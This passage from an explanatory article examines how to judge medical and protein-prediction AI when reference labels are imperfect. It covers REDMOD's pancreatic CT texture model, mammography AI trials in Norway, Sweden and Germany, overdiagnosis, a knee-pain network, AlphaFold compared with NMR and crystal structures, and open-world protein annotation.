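| Share of all scans labelled correctly | 80% | 85% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 36% | 42% |

BMJ Group calls REDMOD more accurate than radiologists in its press release. REDMOD was more sensitive, but at these rates the radiologists would label more of the scans correctly, because they raise far fewer false alarms and most of the scans came from controls.

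REDMOD's sensitivity is higher than the radiologists' partly because it flagged more people. If the radiologists had also flagged a random 12% of the scans they cleared, they would have raised false alarms on 19% of the controls, as REDMOD did, but found only 46% of the cancers. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* gives a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 79% for REDMOD's sensitivity, so flagging more people doesn't explain all of its advantage.

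The radiologists' results also suggest that some of the signal is visible. They flagged 39% of the future cancers but only 8% of the controls, on scans that other radiologists had cleared during routine care. People looking for early pancreatic cancer evidently notice something that a busy radiologist reading the scan for another reason does not. The gap between REDMOD and the radiologists was wider on scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, where REDMOD flagged 68% of the future cancers and the radiologists flagged 23%. But only 56 of the 219 future patients had such early scans. If the proportion was the same in the test set, it included about 16 of these patients.

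### What the texture features measure

Radiomics turns a medical image into a long list of measurements, many of which describe texture. REDMOD outlines the pancreas automatically, then computes 968 measurements from the pixels inside the outline. Most of the useful ones depend on a wavelet filter, which separates an image's coarse structure from its fine detail.

Suppose a number gives the brightness of each pixel, and two rows of four pixels contain the same shades in the same amounts. The rows then have the same average brightness. The simplest wavelet filter takes the pixels in pairs and records each pair's average and the difference between its two pixels.

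| Pixels | Pair averages (coarse) | Pair differences (fine) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 20, 20 | 10, 20 | 0, 0 |
| 10, 20, 10, 20 | 15, 15 | 10, 10 |

The first row has a coarse change but no fine grain, and the second has fine grain but no coarse change. Applying the filter again to the averages picks out still coarser patterns. A program can then summarise each filtered image with measurements such as how much its values vary.

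The researchers reduced the 968 measurements to 40 by choosing those most closely related to later cancer and least redundant with each other. The ASCO Post reports that 90% of the 40 came from wavelet-filtered images. The model had an AUC of 0.82 with filtered images and 0.74 without them. REDMOD combines the 40 measurements in two ways, with a weighted sum that it converts into a probability and with a series of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before.

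A radiologist may notice that a pancreas looks patchy, but nobody can estimate 40 such quantities by eye and weigh them against each other. Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, said in *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* (GI & Hepatology News) that the relevant information lies "below the threshold of human visual perception".

### Could REDMOD be using a shortcut?

The researchers chose the future patients and controls separately, so any difference between the two groups could help the model, even one unrelated to cancer. Fine texture on a CT scan also depends on the machine, the radiation dose and the software that builds the image. REDMOD's data are much better in this respect than the early COVID-19 collections. The scans came from several hospitals and makes of scanner, and the researchers matched controls to patients by age, sex and date of scan.

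The groups were only loosely matched by age, though. BMJ Group gives an average age of 69 for the future patients and 64 for the controls. The pancreas tends to shrink and accumulate fat as people get older, so a texture model could improve its predictions by detecting signs of age. If ages in each group have a standard deviation of about ten years, which is typical of such studies, exact age alone would give an AUC of about 0.64. That can't fully account for the model's 0.82, but it could account for some of it. Reporting the results separately for people in their fifties, sixties and seventies would show how much.

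The team also tested REDMOD on two outside groups. It correctly cleared 81.3% of 539 people in one and 87.5% of 80 people in the other, a public dataset from the US National Institutes of Health. Both tests measured only specificity, so they show that the false alarm rate doesn't rise sharply on scans from elsewhere, but not that the model still finds cancers in them. A model that had learned a shortcut found only in the original patients' scans could do just as well on these tests.

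On repeat scans of the same patient some months apart, REDMOD gave the same result 90% to 92% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign of reliability, and it rules out random fluctuation as the main source of the score. But a model that had learned to recognise age, or a lifelong peculiarity of the pancreas, would be just as stable. A growing cancer should make the signal stronger over time, but REDMOD's sensitivity rose little as diagnosis approached. It was 68% for scans taken more than 24 months before diagnosis, and 75% both for those taken 12 to 24 months before and for those taken 3 to 12 months before. This may be because the study excluded scans on which the tumour was already visible, which would have been the easiest to detect.

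The most informative check would be whether the abnormal texture appears where the tumour later grows, which Mayo Clinic describes as a question for ongoing research. If the texture is spread evenly through the pancreas, REDMOD may be identifying people whose pancreas is prone to cancer, or already reacting to one, without detecting the cancer itself. That could still be useful to a doctor.

### What an alarm is worth

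In the test set, 13% of the scans came from people who would develop cancer, far more than in any group that a hospital would screen. Suppose REDMOD is run on scans from 10,000 people, of whom 1% will develop the disease. It would flag 73 of the 100 future patients and about 1,870 of the 9,900 others, so about 4% of its alarms would be right. For the radiologists the share would be about 5%, and they would raise less than half as many alarms. With the 87.5% specificity from the small public dataset, REDMOD's share would be about 6%.

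Doctors would probably use REDMOD on people at higher risk. Pancreatic cancer can cause diabetes, and Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer's *Could AI Help Detect the Pancreatic Cancers We Usually Miss?* (2026) reports that about a quarter of patients develop diabetes in the three years before their cancer diagnosis. British guidelines already recommend urgent imaging for people with new diabetes and unexplained weight loss, but the scans often look normal. The article suggests that an alarm from REDMOD, together with other factors, might raise such a person's three-year risk from 3% to between 12% and 15%. The test-set figures give a slightly lower risk of 11%, while a negative result would lower the risk to about 1%.

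Doctors also face a practical problem when a model flags a patient whose scan looks normal. When a mammogram is suspicious, they can take more detailed images of the area and remove a sample. Goenka told GI & Hepatology News that no equivalent procedure exists yet for patients REDMOD flags, and that nobody has tested the model at a realistic base rate.

Models that look for a tumour already present on the scan have much lower false alarm rates. PANDA had a specificity of 99.9% on 20,530 consecutive patients, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026). That is about 1 false alarm per 1,000 healthy people, compared with 189 for REDMOD. PANDA also detected more cancers than the average radiologist, so it too found something that people missed. However, the review found no evidence that any AI for pancreatic imaging had led to earlier diagnosis or longer survival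 in practice. The evidence for texture models is even weaker. All ten studies reviewed in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Radiomics in the Early Detection of Pancreatic Cancer* (2025) used old scans.

REDMOD's developers have started AI-PACED, a trial that follows patients forward in time. According to Mayo Clinic's *AI-Augmented Imaging For Early Detection Of Pancreatic Cancer*, participants must be between 50 and 85, have developed diabetes within the past 180 days, and score at least 3 on ENDPAC, a measure of cancer risk based on age and on changes in weight and blood sugar. The National Cancer Institute describes three groups. One has CT scans and blood tests at the start, after 6 months and after 12 months, another has only the blood tests, and the third only has its medical records monitored. Researchers check the records of all three groups for cancer for up to three years.

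The trial will compare REDMOD's false alarms with the radiologists' and count the further tests they lead to. It will also compare how early each identifies a cancer, with neither having access to the other's reading. But it won't provide much evidence about sensitivity. Clinical Trials Finder's *A Screening Program to Improve the Early Detection of Sporadic Pancreatic Cancer* lists a planned enrolment of 100 people. At a three-year risk of 3%, about three of them would develop the disease, and not all three would be in the group that has scans. Participants also choose their own group, so people who are more worried or more ill may choose the scans. The trial's main purpose is to find out whether such a programme is feasible.

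### Fat loss and a shrinking pancreas

A signal is easier to trust if something known to happen in the body could produce it. In October 2026 another Mayo Clinic team reported a possible source after using software to measure fat and muscle on the abdominal scans of 1,825 people with pancreatic cancer and 3,650 controls. OncLive's *Body Composition Changes on CT Scans May Help Identify Pancreatic Cancer Risk* (2026) reports that the patients lost fat faster than the controls over the three years before diagnosis, both under the skin and around the organs. Differences in muscle appeared mostly in the last year before diagnosis. The researchers had matched the controls for age, sex and diabetes, according to Khusainov's Russian-language article on the study (2026), so diabetes alone should not explain the difference.

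These changes would be hard for a radiologist to notice, because a single scan shows how much fat someone has but not how fast they are losing it. The changes are also far from specific to cancer, and the measurements distinguished future patients from controls only moderately well.

It is unclear whether fat or muscle loss appears first. Dana-Farber, a cancer institute in Boston, describes an analysis of nearly 3,000 scans in which muscle loss was detectable up to 18 months before diagnosis and fat loss only about 6 months before, the reverse of the Mayo Clinic result. *Adipose tissue and skeletal muscle wasting precede clinical diagnosis of pancreatic cancer* (2023) compared 714 patients with 1,748 controls and found that the patients were also more likely to smoke and to have had diabetes. Smoking could itself affect weight.

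REDMOD's score can't come directly from fat loss, since REDMOD uses only pixels inside the pancreas and the Mayo Clinic team measured fat outside it. A change in the pancreas itself would be closer to what REDMOD measures. *Accelerated Pancreatic Volume Loss as a Potential Pre-Diagnostic Imaging Biomarker* (2026) measured the pancreas on repeated scans of 40 people who later developed the cancer and 61 who did not. More than a year before diagnosis, the pancreas was already shrinking faster in those who developed the cancer, whether or not they had diabetes. In tissue samples from a partly overlapping group, the researchers found inflammation and remodelling next to cancers and advanced precancerous growths. They had not compared scans and tissue from the same patients, so they could not say whether these changes caused the shrinkage.

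If the tissue around an early tumour becomes inflamed and shrinks, the tissue's texture on a scan would probably change too. This makes REDMOD's signal more plausible but doesn't establish what the signal is. Researchers could investigate this by measuring fat loss and pancreas volume in REDMOD's own patients, then checking how well its score still predicts cancer among patients with similar measurements of both.

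### Breast cancers marked four years early

Mammography models usually mark the place on the image that raised their score, so researchers can check whether a tumour later appeared there. A team in Norway did this with two models, the commercial Lunit INSIGHT MMG and one developed by the Norwegian Computing Center. They ran both on 130,031 screening examinations that 42,371 women had at one hospital between 2008 and 2018. The national programme invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years, and two radiologists read each examination independently.

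The team published two studies of the highest scores, one of women who developed cancer and one that also examined women who didn't. The first, *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026), started with 281 women whose cancer had been found at screening and who had attended the two previous rounds. It included only those whose two earlier examinations had both scored in a model's top 10%. That left 43 women for the commercial model and 47 for the Norwegian one, 61 in total, since some women were in both groups. The table shows how many had a mark at the site of the tumour in at least one view of the breast.

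| | Commercial model (43 women) | Norwegian model (47 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before diagnosis | 26 (61%) | 27 (57%) |
| Two years before | 35 (81%) | 35 (75%) |
| At diagnosis | 42 (98%) | 44 (94%) |

Two experienced radiologists then examined the earlier images, knowing where the tumour had eventually appeared. The commercial model had marked the tumour site four years ahead in 26 women. The radiologists saw nothing at that site in 13 of them, something non-specific in 10, a subtle sign in 2 and an obvious one in 1. Their results for the Norwegian model's 27 women were almost the same. In both groups, the radiologists considered 89% of the correctly marked images either negative or too vague to justify calling the woman back.

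This is stronger evidence of a valid signal than REDMOD has so far. A model that had only detected the mammography machine or the woman's age could mark the right spot only by chance. The marks had to lie inside the tumour's boundary, and the median invasive tumour was only 11 to 15 mm across even at diagnosis. Chance could therefore explain some matches but hardly more than half, even if a model sometimes marks several places. Checking how often marks fall on the same spot in the woman's other breast would give a more precise estimate of how often matches occur by chance.

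The percentages apply only to women with high scores in both earlier rounds. Among all 281 women, one model gave high scores in both rounds and marked the right place four years ahead for only 9%, and the other did so for 10%. The two radiologists were also reviewing earlier readings from their own hospital, so they may have been generous to their colleagues when judging what counted as a subtle sign.

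A more important missing figure is the share of healthy women who also had two high scores in a row. The commercial model gave two high scores to 15% of the women who developed cancer. Two high scores would be a strong warning if only 1% of healthy women had them, but a very weak one if 10% did.

### High scores in women without cancer

The second study examined the false alarms. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, drew two random samples of 120 examinations from those that both models had placed in their top 5%. One sample came from women whose cancer was found at that screening, and the other from women whom both radiologists had cleared and who then had two more negative screening rounds.

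| What the models had marked | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Calcifications alone | 68–72% | 25% |
| Mass with smooth or unclear edges | 13–14% | 27% |
| Mass with spikes | 0% | 29% |

The column for cancer gives the feature that radiologists saw at the tumour. Calcifications are small deposits of calcium, common in healthy breasts but sometimes a sign of cancer. In the sample of women without cancer, about three quarters of the calcifications were hazy and indistinct, compared with a quarter in the sample with cancer. Fine grains of varied shape, which radiologists consider much more suspicious, made up 1% of the calcifications in women without cancer and 38% in women with it. The models had evidently learned that calcifications matter but were not as good as radiologists at telling harmless ones from suspicious ones.

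People also had an advantage because they could see how a breast had changed, while neither model could use earlier images. The two reviewing radiologists scored 93% of the false alarms as normal when they had the woman's earlier mammograms, but only 58% when they didn't. A cluster of calcium that has looked the same for years is less worrying than a new one. The reviewers knew that none of these women had cancer, so both percentages are probably too high, but that doesn't explain the difference between them.

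Slightly less than 90% of the examinations with scores in a model's top 5% did not involve cancer. The share was about 93% for the top 10%, the threshold in the first study. But fewer than 1% of all examinations involved a cancer found at screening or before the next round, so a top-5% score raised the probability of cancer more than tenfold.

The two samples also show that whether an alarm counts as false depends heavily on the length of follow-up. Each of the 61 women in the first study had a high score four years before diagnosis and then a negative screening round. Anyone checking the model's alarms after two years would have counted hers as a mistake. The second study avoided most such errors by requiring up to six years without cancer, but its design also excluded women who had no visible signs when the model flagged them and later developed cancer. Neither study can therefore show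 how often a woman with a high score and a normal-looking mammogram goes on to develop cancer, which is what a doctor most needs to know.

### Screening with AI in Sweden and Germany

A Swedish trial tested what happens when radiologists see a model's output and decide whether to act on it, which studies of old images can't show. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software's score determined whether the images were read by one or two radiologists, who could also see its marks. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

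| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, called interval cancers, are a useful outcome because they include tumours that the readers missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse, and it did. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings with AI support.

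The design doesn't separate the model's contribution from the radiologists'. A radiologist still had to agree to call each woman back, so the extra cancers were mostly ones that people could recognise, or at least found suspicious, with the software's help. If the software marked an area where the radiologist saw nothing, as in the Norwegian images, the woman may well have had no further tests.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) followed about 463,000 women at 12 German screening sites, including about 261,000 whose radiologists used AI. When a radiologist called an examination normal but the software had classified it as highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The researchers called this the safety net.

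The alert appeared for 3,959 examinations, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them. Of the 541 women who then came back for further tests, 204 had breast cancer. That is 38%, about twice the share among all women called back in the AI group. In these 204 cases, the model's result differed from a radiologist's initial reading, and a tissue sample confirmed that the model was right.

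But a second radiologist also read each examination and might have caught some of the 204 cancers, so the programme would not necessarily have missed them all without AI. Radiologists rejected 2,882 alerts. Some of those women may have had cancers too faint for anyone to see, which the study could identify only through later diagnoses. Screening with AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and slightly fewer women had to come back for tests. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the researchers had to adjust statistically for differences between the groups, which is less reliable than assigning women at random.

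### Why finding more cancers may not mean preventing more harm

A tissue sample can prove that a model found a real cancer, but not that the woman benefited from the discovery. The finding may be an overdiagnosis, which Martiniussen and colleagues define as the detection of cancers that would not have become apparent during a woman's lifetime without screening. Some cancers grow so slowly that the woman would have died of something else before they caused symptoms. Unlike a false alarm, overdiagnosis involves a real cancer, and it can be more harmful because the woman may have surgery or radiotherapy that she didn't need.

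In the Swedish trial, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity in the trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 338 / (338 + 93) = 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and an overdiagnosed cancer raises sensitivity just as much as a dangerous one.

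The other 65 or so extra cancers would either have been found at the next screening or later, or never have caused trouble. For women in the first group, earlier diagnosis may make treatment easier. An interim report on the trial found that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, meaning they had grown into the surrounding tissue. The other 23 were still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, and overdiagnosis is a particular concern with these because many never become invasive.

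Nobody can tell whether an individual woman's cancer would have harmed her, since doctors treat almost everyone they diagnose, but comparing groups over time can help show how often AI finds harmless cancers. If AI mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers found in later screening rounds, and the totals in the two groups should gradually converge. A lasting excess in the AI group would point to overdiagnosis. Deaths from breast cancer would be even more informative, but a trial needs many more women and years to measure them.

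Retrospective studies can hide overdiagnosis. All the women in the first Norwegian study had cancers found by screening, so some of the tumours that the models marked four years early may have been harmless. Overdiagnosis is less of a concern in REDMOD's results, because few people diagnosed with pancreatic cancer would have stayed well if the cancer had gone undetected. It could still arise in practice if doctors acted on the model's alarms and found precancerous growths that would never have become cancer.

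### Pain that the knee grade doesn't explain

For some conditions, the outcome that matters is how the patient feels. The knee pain model mentioned above is an early example. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson et al., 2021) examined why Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than White patients whose X-rays have the same grade. One common explanation was that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress. Another possibility was that the grading system left out damage that matters, since doctors developed it in the 1950s in largely White British populations.

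The researchers trained a network on X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict each patient's own pain score. On patients it had not seen in training, its predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, while the radiologists' grade explained 10%. To measure how much of the racial gap each one accounted for, they compared the gap in pain before and after adjusting for it:

share explained = 1 − (gap after adjustment / gap before adjustment)

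The grade explained 9% of the gap and the network's prediction explained 43%. If Black patients' pain scores were 10 points worse on average, the gap would still be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade, but 5.7 points among patients with the same prediction. The researchers concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from features of the knee that the grade leaves out. If so, doctors who use the grade to decide who needs a new knee may be turning away patients whose knees are badly damaged.

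The result could also be explained by the network recognising race, which networks can do from X-rays. Black patients in the data reported more pain, so a network could lower its errors by predicting more pain for anyone it recognised as Black. Adjusting for its output would then shrink the racial gap even if it had found nothing new in the knee. Other researchers trained networks to "predict" beer drinking from the same collection, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, so its images do contain clues about the clinic and the equipment.

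Pierson and colleagues found that a diverse set of training patients was essential to the improvement. That fits their explanation, because a network can't learn signs that are rare among its training patients. It also fits the alternative, because a network trained only on White patients couldn't learn a link between race and pain.

Both explanations have to account for the network's better overall prediction of pain, but part of that advantage may not depend on a new sign in the images. The grade has only five steps and was not designed to predict pain, while the network produced a continuous score fitted directly to pain. That score still left 84% of the variation in pain unexplained.

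Comparing a patient's two knees would separate the explanations better, because the patient's race, clinic and way of describing pain are the same for both. If a radiologist has given both knees the same grade and the network can still predict which one hurts more, the information must come from the knees.

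## Proteins: when the reference structure or annotation is wrong or missing

Developers usually score a protein model against database entries that describe a protein's structure or function. A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. A structure entry lists the positions of the protein's atoms, and a functional annotation records what the protein does, such as speeding up a certain chemical reaction. People produce both kinds of entry by interpreting evidence, as radiologists do when they read scans, although the entries look more objective than a radiologist's opinion. For most proteins, nobody has done experiments to determine the structure or function.

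### From measurements to a structure

Researchers infer the positions of a protein's atoms from indirect measurements. Crystallographers send X-rays through a crystal of the protein and calculate a density map, which shows where its electrons are in three dimensions. They then build a chain of atoms that fits the map. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), researchers freeze many copies of the protein and combine pictures of them into a similar map.

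Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) works on proteins in solution and provides less direct evidence. Some of its signals, called NOESY peaks, appear when two hydrogen atoms are within about 5 ångströms of each other (an ångström, or Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Others, called chemical shifts, depend on each atom's surroundings. Experimenters use software to find shapes that fit the measurements, then deposit a set of perhaps 20 in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures.

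A deposited structure can therefore be wrong even if the measurements are good. Someone may have overlooked a peak or traced the chain wrongly through a blurred part of a map.

Every two years, a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) tests how well models predict protein structures. As *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains, the organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures other researchers have just solved or are still solving, and competitors have three weeks to submit predictions. *Target highlights in CASP14* (Alexander, Lepore and colleagues, 2021) reports that 39 research groups offered 65 proteins and complexes for the 2020 contest. The organisers had to cancel eight because nobody had solved the structures in time.

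The main score, GDT_TS, is an agreement metric. The organisers lay the prediction over the experimental structure and find the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within 1 Å of its experimental position. They repeat this for 2, 4 and 8 Å and average the four percentages. If 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the amino acids are within these distances, the prediction scores 77.5.

AlphaFold2, a later version of the network that Buckner discussed, had a median GDT_TS score of 92.4 in 2020. *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR* (Fowler and Williamson, 2022) reports that only 5 of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of the five were parts of larger complexes, which AlphaFold2 was not designed to predict. The other two were small proteins that should have been easy, and experimenters had solved both by NMR. Their low scores could mean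 either that AlphaFold2 predicted them badly, because it had learned from crystal structures and proteins behave differently in solution, or that the NMR structures were wrong.

### A structure that experimenters corrected

One of the two proteins, target T1029, had a best score of only about 45. Fowler and Williamson checked the NMR structure with ANSURR, a method that compares two estimates of how flexible each part of the chain is, one from the measured chemical shifts and the other from a proposed structure and the bonds that hold it together. The two should match if the structure is right. On this test, 51% of all the competitors' predictions did better than the best of the deposited NMR shapes.

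The experimenters had left many peaks that were present in the spectra off their NOESY peak list. They reanalyzed the spectra and recalculated the structure using AlphaFold2's prediction as a guide, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call "inverse structure determination" in *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. The new structure was very similar to the prediction, but its ANSURR score was still slightly lower.

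The similarity alone would be weak evidence that AlphaFold2 was right, since its prediction had guided the recalculation. Stronger evidence came from the original spectra, which contained the missing peaks, and from the chemical shifts, which fitted the predictions better than they fitted the first NMR structure.

For the other protein, target T1027, the best score was 67, and ANSURR rated the NMR structure above every prediction. Parts of this protein move a great deal, so no single structure describes it well. In one flexible stretch, AlphaFold2 missed a short helix that the chemical shifts supported, and in another it predicted a helix that they did not support. Both proteins had low agreement scores, but the main fault was in the reference structure for the first protein and in the prediction for T1027.

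### Why measurements can settle a disagreement

Comparing two structures shows only how much they differ. Measurements can show which is closer to the real protein, because each structure implies something about what the instrument should have recorded. For example, if two hydrogen atoms are 3 Å apart in one structure and 15 Å apart in the other, a NOESY peak for that pair supports the first.

Huang and colleagues scored the models in the contest in this way. Recall was the share of NOESY peaks that a model could explain, and precision was the share of the model's short distances that appeared as peaks. They combined these into an F1 score, written F below. Neighbouring atoms along a chain are always close together, so even a limp, unfolded chain explains many peaks. The researchers therefore rescaled the result:

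DP = (F − F of a limp chain) / (F of an ideal structure − F of a limp chain)

If a model has an F of 0.85, a limp chain has 0.60 and an ideal structure has 0.95, then DP is (0.85 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.71. Accurate models generally score above 0.60.

This check still depends on a person deciding which marks in a spectrum are peaks. If they miss a real one, a model with the correct distance will seem to have predicted a peak that isn't there. ANSURR was useful for T1029 partly because it relies on chemical shifts rather than the list of peaks.

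Fowler and Williamson then applied ANSURR to 904 human proteins that had both an NMR structure and an AlphaFold2 prediction. On a scale from 0 to 200, the predictions scored 28 points higher on average. They scored at least 50 points higher than the NMR structures for 273 proteins (30%) and at least 50 points lower for 22 (2%). When the researchers used only the best shape in each deposited NMR set, the predictions' average lead fell to 2 points, because experimenters had often found a shape about as good as the prediction but deposited it alongside worse ones.

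Most of AlphaFold2's advantage came from hydrogen bonds, weak links that make a folded chain stiffer. The NMR structures tended to have too few of these bonds and were too floppy. AlphaFold2's lead was largest, at 45 points, for proteins made of flat sheets, in which the bonds are hard to place correctly. Stiffness alone would not be enough to score well on the test, because bonds in the wrong places would worsen the match with the chemical shifts. The chemical shifts also came from the same samples as the NMR structures, which should have favoured NMR.

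Some of the 22 large NMR wins occurred because experimenters had studied only a fragment of a protein, whose loose ends behave differently from the same stretch in the whole chain. In other cases AlphaFold2 was wrong. In one, it predicted an unbroken helix where the data showed a break. AlphaFold2's confidence score, averaged over the parts of that protein, was only 58 out of 100.

*AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* tested predictions for small, fairly rigid proteins without using ANSURR, comparing them with NOESY peaks and data on the orientation of bonds. The predictions fitted these data as well as or better than structures that experts had calculated from the same data. This is a demanding test for AlphaFold, because the experts had adjusted their structures to fit the measurements and AlphaFold had not used them. Huang and colleagues report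 a similar result for a bacterial membrane protein in the 2020 contest, where some teams that ignored the NMR data produced models that fitted the data better than models from teams that had used them.

Measurements can also test a prediction when no reference structure exists. In cross-linking experiments, researchers add a chemical that links nearby amino acids in a cell, then identify the linked pairs. A correct structure should place the amino acids in each pair close enough for the chemical to link them. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a study of human cells in which confident predictions for proteins without an experimental structure satisfied 92% of the links within a chain. For structures in the Protein Data Bank, the figure was 89% to 99%.

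### Confident predictions that were wrong

AlphaFold does less well against good crystallographic data. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested whether predictions might be more accurate than the deposited structures they are scored against. They selected 102 high-quality density maps that they had calculated without using any deposited structure. They had used AlphaFold predictions to calculate the maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

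The deposited structures had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. Many predictions were slightly bent or had two parts of the protein at the wrong angle to each other. When the researchers reshaped the predictions to remove these distortions, the correlation rose only to 0.67.

Some difference is normal because the same protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of experimental structures of the same protein from different types of crystal. The table includes side chains, which are the parts that differ between amino acids and often determine what a protein can bind.

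| | Prediction and deposited structure | Two experimental structures |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance between matching carbon atoms | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Side chains in clearly different positions | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that the density map clearly rules out | 7% | 2% |

The side chains in the first column come from regions where AlphaFold was at least moderately confident. An agreement score would count all of the 20% that differ from the reference structure as errors. The maps show that about a third of these are errors but don't settle the rest, so the real error rate is between 7% and 20%. In one unsettled case, the map was faint where the two structures differed. The side chain probably takes several positions there, and AlphaFold may have predicted one of the less common ones.

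Errors were just as frequent in the parts that matter most to biologists. Publications about these proteins named 733 individual amino acids, and the maps ruled out AlphaFold's position for 53 of them, also 7%.

AlphaFold's confidence was informative but not a guarantee.

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Share of amino acids more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
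| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Under 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

These results are compatible with the NMR comparisons. Terwilliger and colleagues chose good density maps, which show where nearly every atom is and leave a crystallographer little room for error. NMR data leave more gaps for experimenters to fill, and a network trained on thousands of crystal structures may fill them better than they do. Disagreement with AlphaFold is therefore a better reason to doubt an NMR structure than to doubt a high-quality crystal structure.

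Cryo-EM maps vary more in sharpness. Cragnolini, Kryshtafovych and Topf (2021), in *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14*, adjusted the best predictions for seven targets to fit their maps. The adjusted predictions were close to the reference structures and fitted the maps better in some regions. But Hryc and Baker (2022), in *AlphaFold2 and CryoEM*, warn that AlphaFold2's structures can be incorrect if nobody checks them against experimental data. CASP still scores predictions for cryo-EM targets against the experimenters' structure. According to *Cryo‐EM Analysis in CASP16*, ranking the predictions by their fit to the maps instead gave similar results in the previous round, so errors in the reference structures probably had little effect on the overall ranking.

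Experimenters now also use AlphaFold to produce reference structures. *Protocol for deriving distance restraints from AlphaFold* describes how to use distances from a confident prediction to work out which pairs of atoms caused which NOESY peaks. This saves work, but it makes the structure a less independent test of AlphaFold. If a wrong prediction leads an experimenter to misread some peaks, the structure and the prediction will agree because they share the mistake.

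### Annotations and the open-world problem

Before a protein can be annotated, a laboratory has to test what it does and publish the result. A curator then reads the paper and records the finding in a standard vocabulary. The Gene Ontology, for example, is a catalogue of terms for what proteins do and where in the cell they do it. The Enzyme Commission (EC) system gives each reaction a number with four parts, from general to specific. In 2.7.1.92, the first three parts indicate that the enzyme attaches phosphate to a molecule such as a sugar, and the last part identifies the molecule.

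Few protein annotations come directly from experiments. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) cite estimates ranging from less than 0.5% to 15% for the share of proteins in UniProt, the most widely used database, that are linked to experimental data. Software has copied most of the other annotations from proteins with similar sequences. This copying often gives wrong results when a gene was duplicated during evolution and one copy took on a new function. In some families of these related proteins, called paralogs, up to 80% have the wrong label. Curators also miss published results, so the database can still list a protein as "unknown" years after its function was published.

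A blank in the database therefore means only that nobody has recorded a function. As *Phylogenetic Profiling* puts it, the absence of an annotation is not evidence that the function is absent, a principle called the open-world assumption. Most scoring methods nevertheless treat a blank as a "no", so they count a correct new prediction as a false positive. If the recorded functions are all correct, the effect on precision is:

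precision against the database = true precision × share of correct predictions already recorded

Suppose two models each predict 100 functions. The first mostly makes predictions about well-studied proteins and the second about neglected ones.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 70 | 85 |
| Correct and already recorded | 63 | 51 |
| Precision against the database | 63% | 51% |
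| True precision | 70% | 85% |

Scoring against the database understates the precision of both models and ranks them in the wrong order. If the database contained the same share of each model's correct predictions, the scores would still be too low but the order would be right.

Precision measured against the database is a lower bound on true precision. Curators can add an upper bound by looking for evidence against the unrecorded predictions. If they refute 10 of the second model's 49 unrecorded predictions, its true precision is between 51% and 90%.

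### Waiting for new annotations

The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), a contest similar to CASP, deals with part of the problem by waiting for new annotations. According to *LAFA*, teams submit predictions for a large set of proteins, curators add annotations over the following months or years, and the organisers score the predictions against those additions. *On the state of protein function prediction* reports that the fourth contest involved 148 methods and 46,205 proteins, and that the organisers waited five years, longer than in any earlier round.

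Later experiments show that some apparent false positives were correct, but only for proteins that a laboratory happened to study. Correct predictions about neglected proteins may remain unrecorded for much longer. The fourth contest also introduced a separate category for proteins that already had some experimental annotations, to test whether a method can find what is missing from an existing entry. The methods did worse on these proteins.

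Researchers can also run experiments to supply missing annotations. For the third contest, they mutated genes across the whole genomes of a yeast and a bacterium, then tested which mutations affected the ability to move or to form biofilms, the slimy layers in which microbes grow on surfaces. This work and some smaller tests on fruit flies produced new annotations for more than 1,000 genes, according to *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction*. These screens also provide actual negative results. If bacteria move normally without a working copy of a gene, that is evidence that the gene isn't needed for movement, although another gene might be compensating for the loss. The best methods beat simple baselines on the yeast and the flies but left considerable room for improvement, so missing annotations were not the only reason for their low scores elsewhere.

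### Features that match missing annotations

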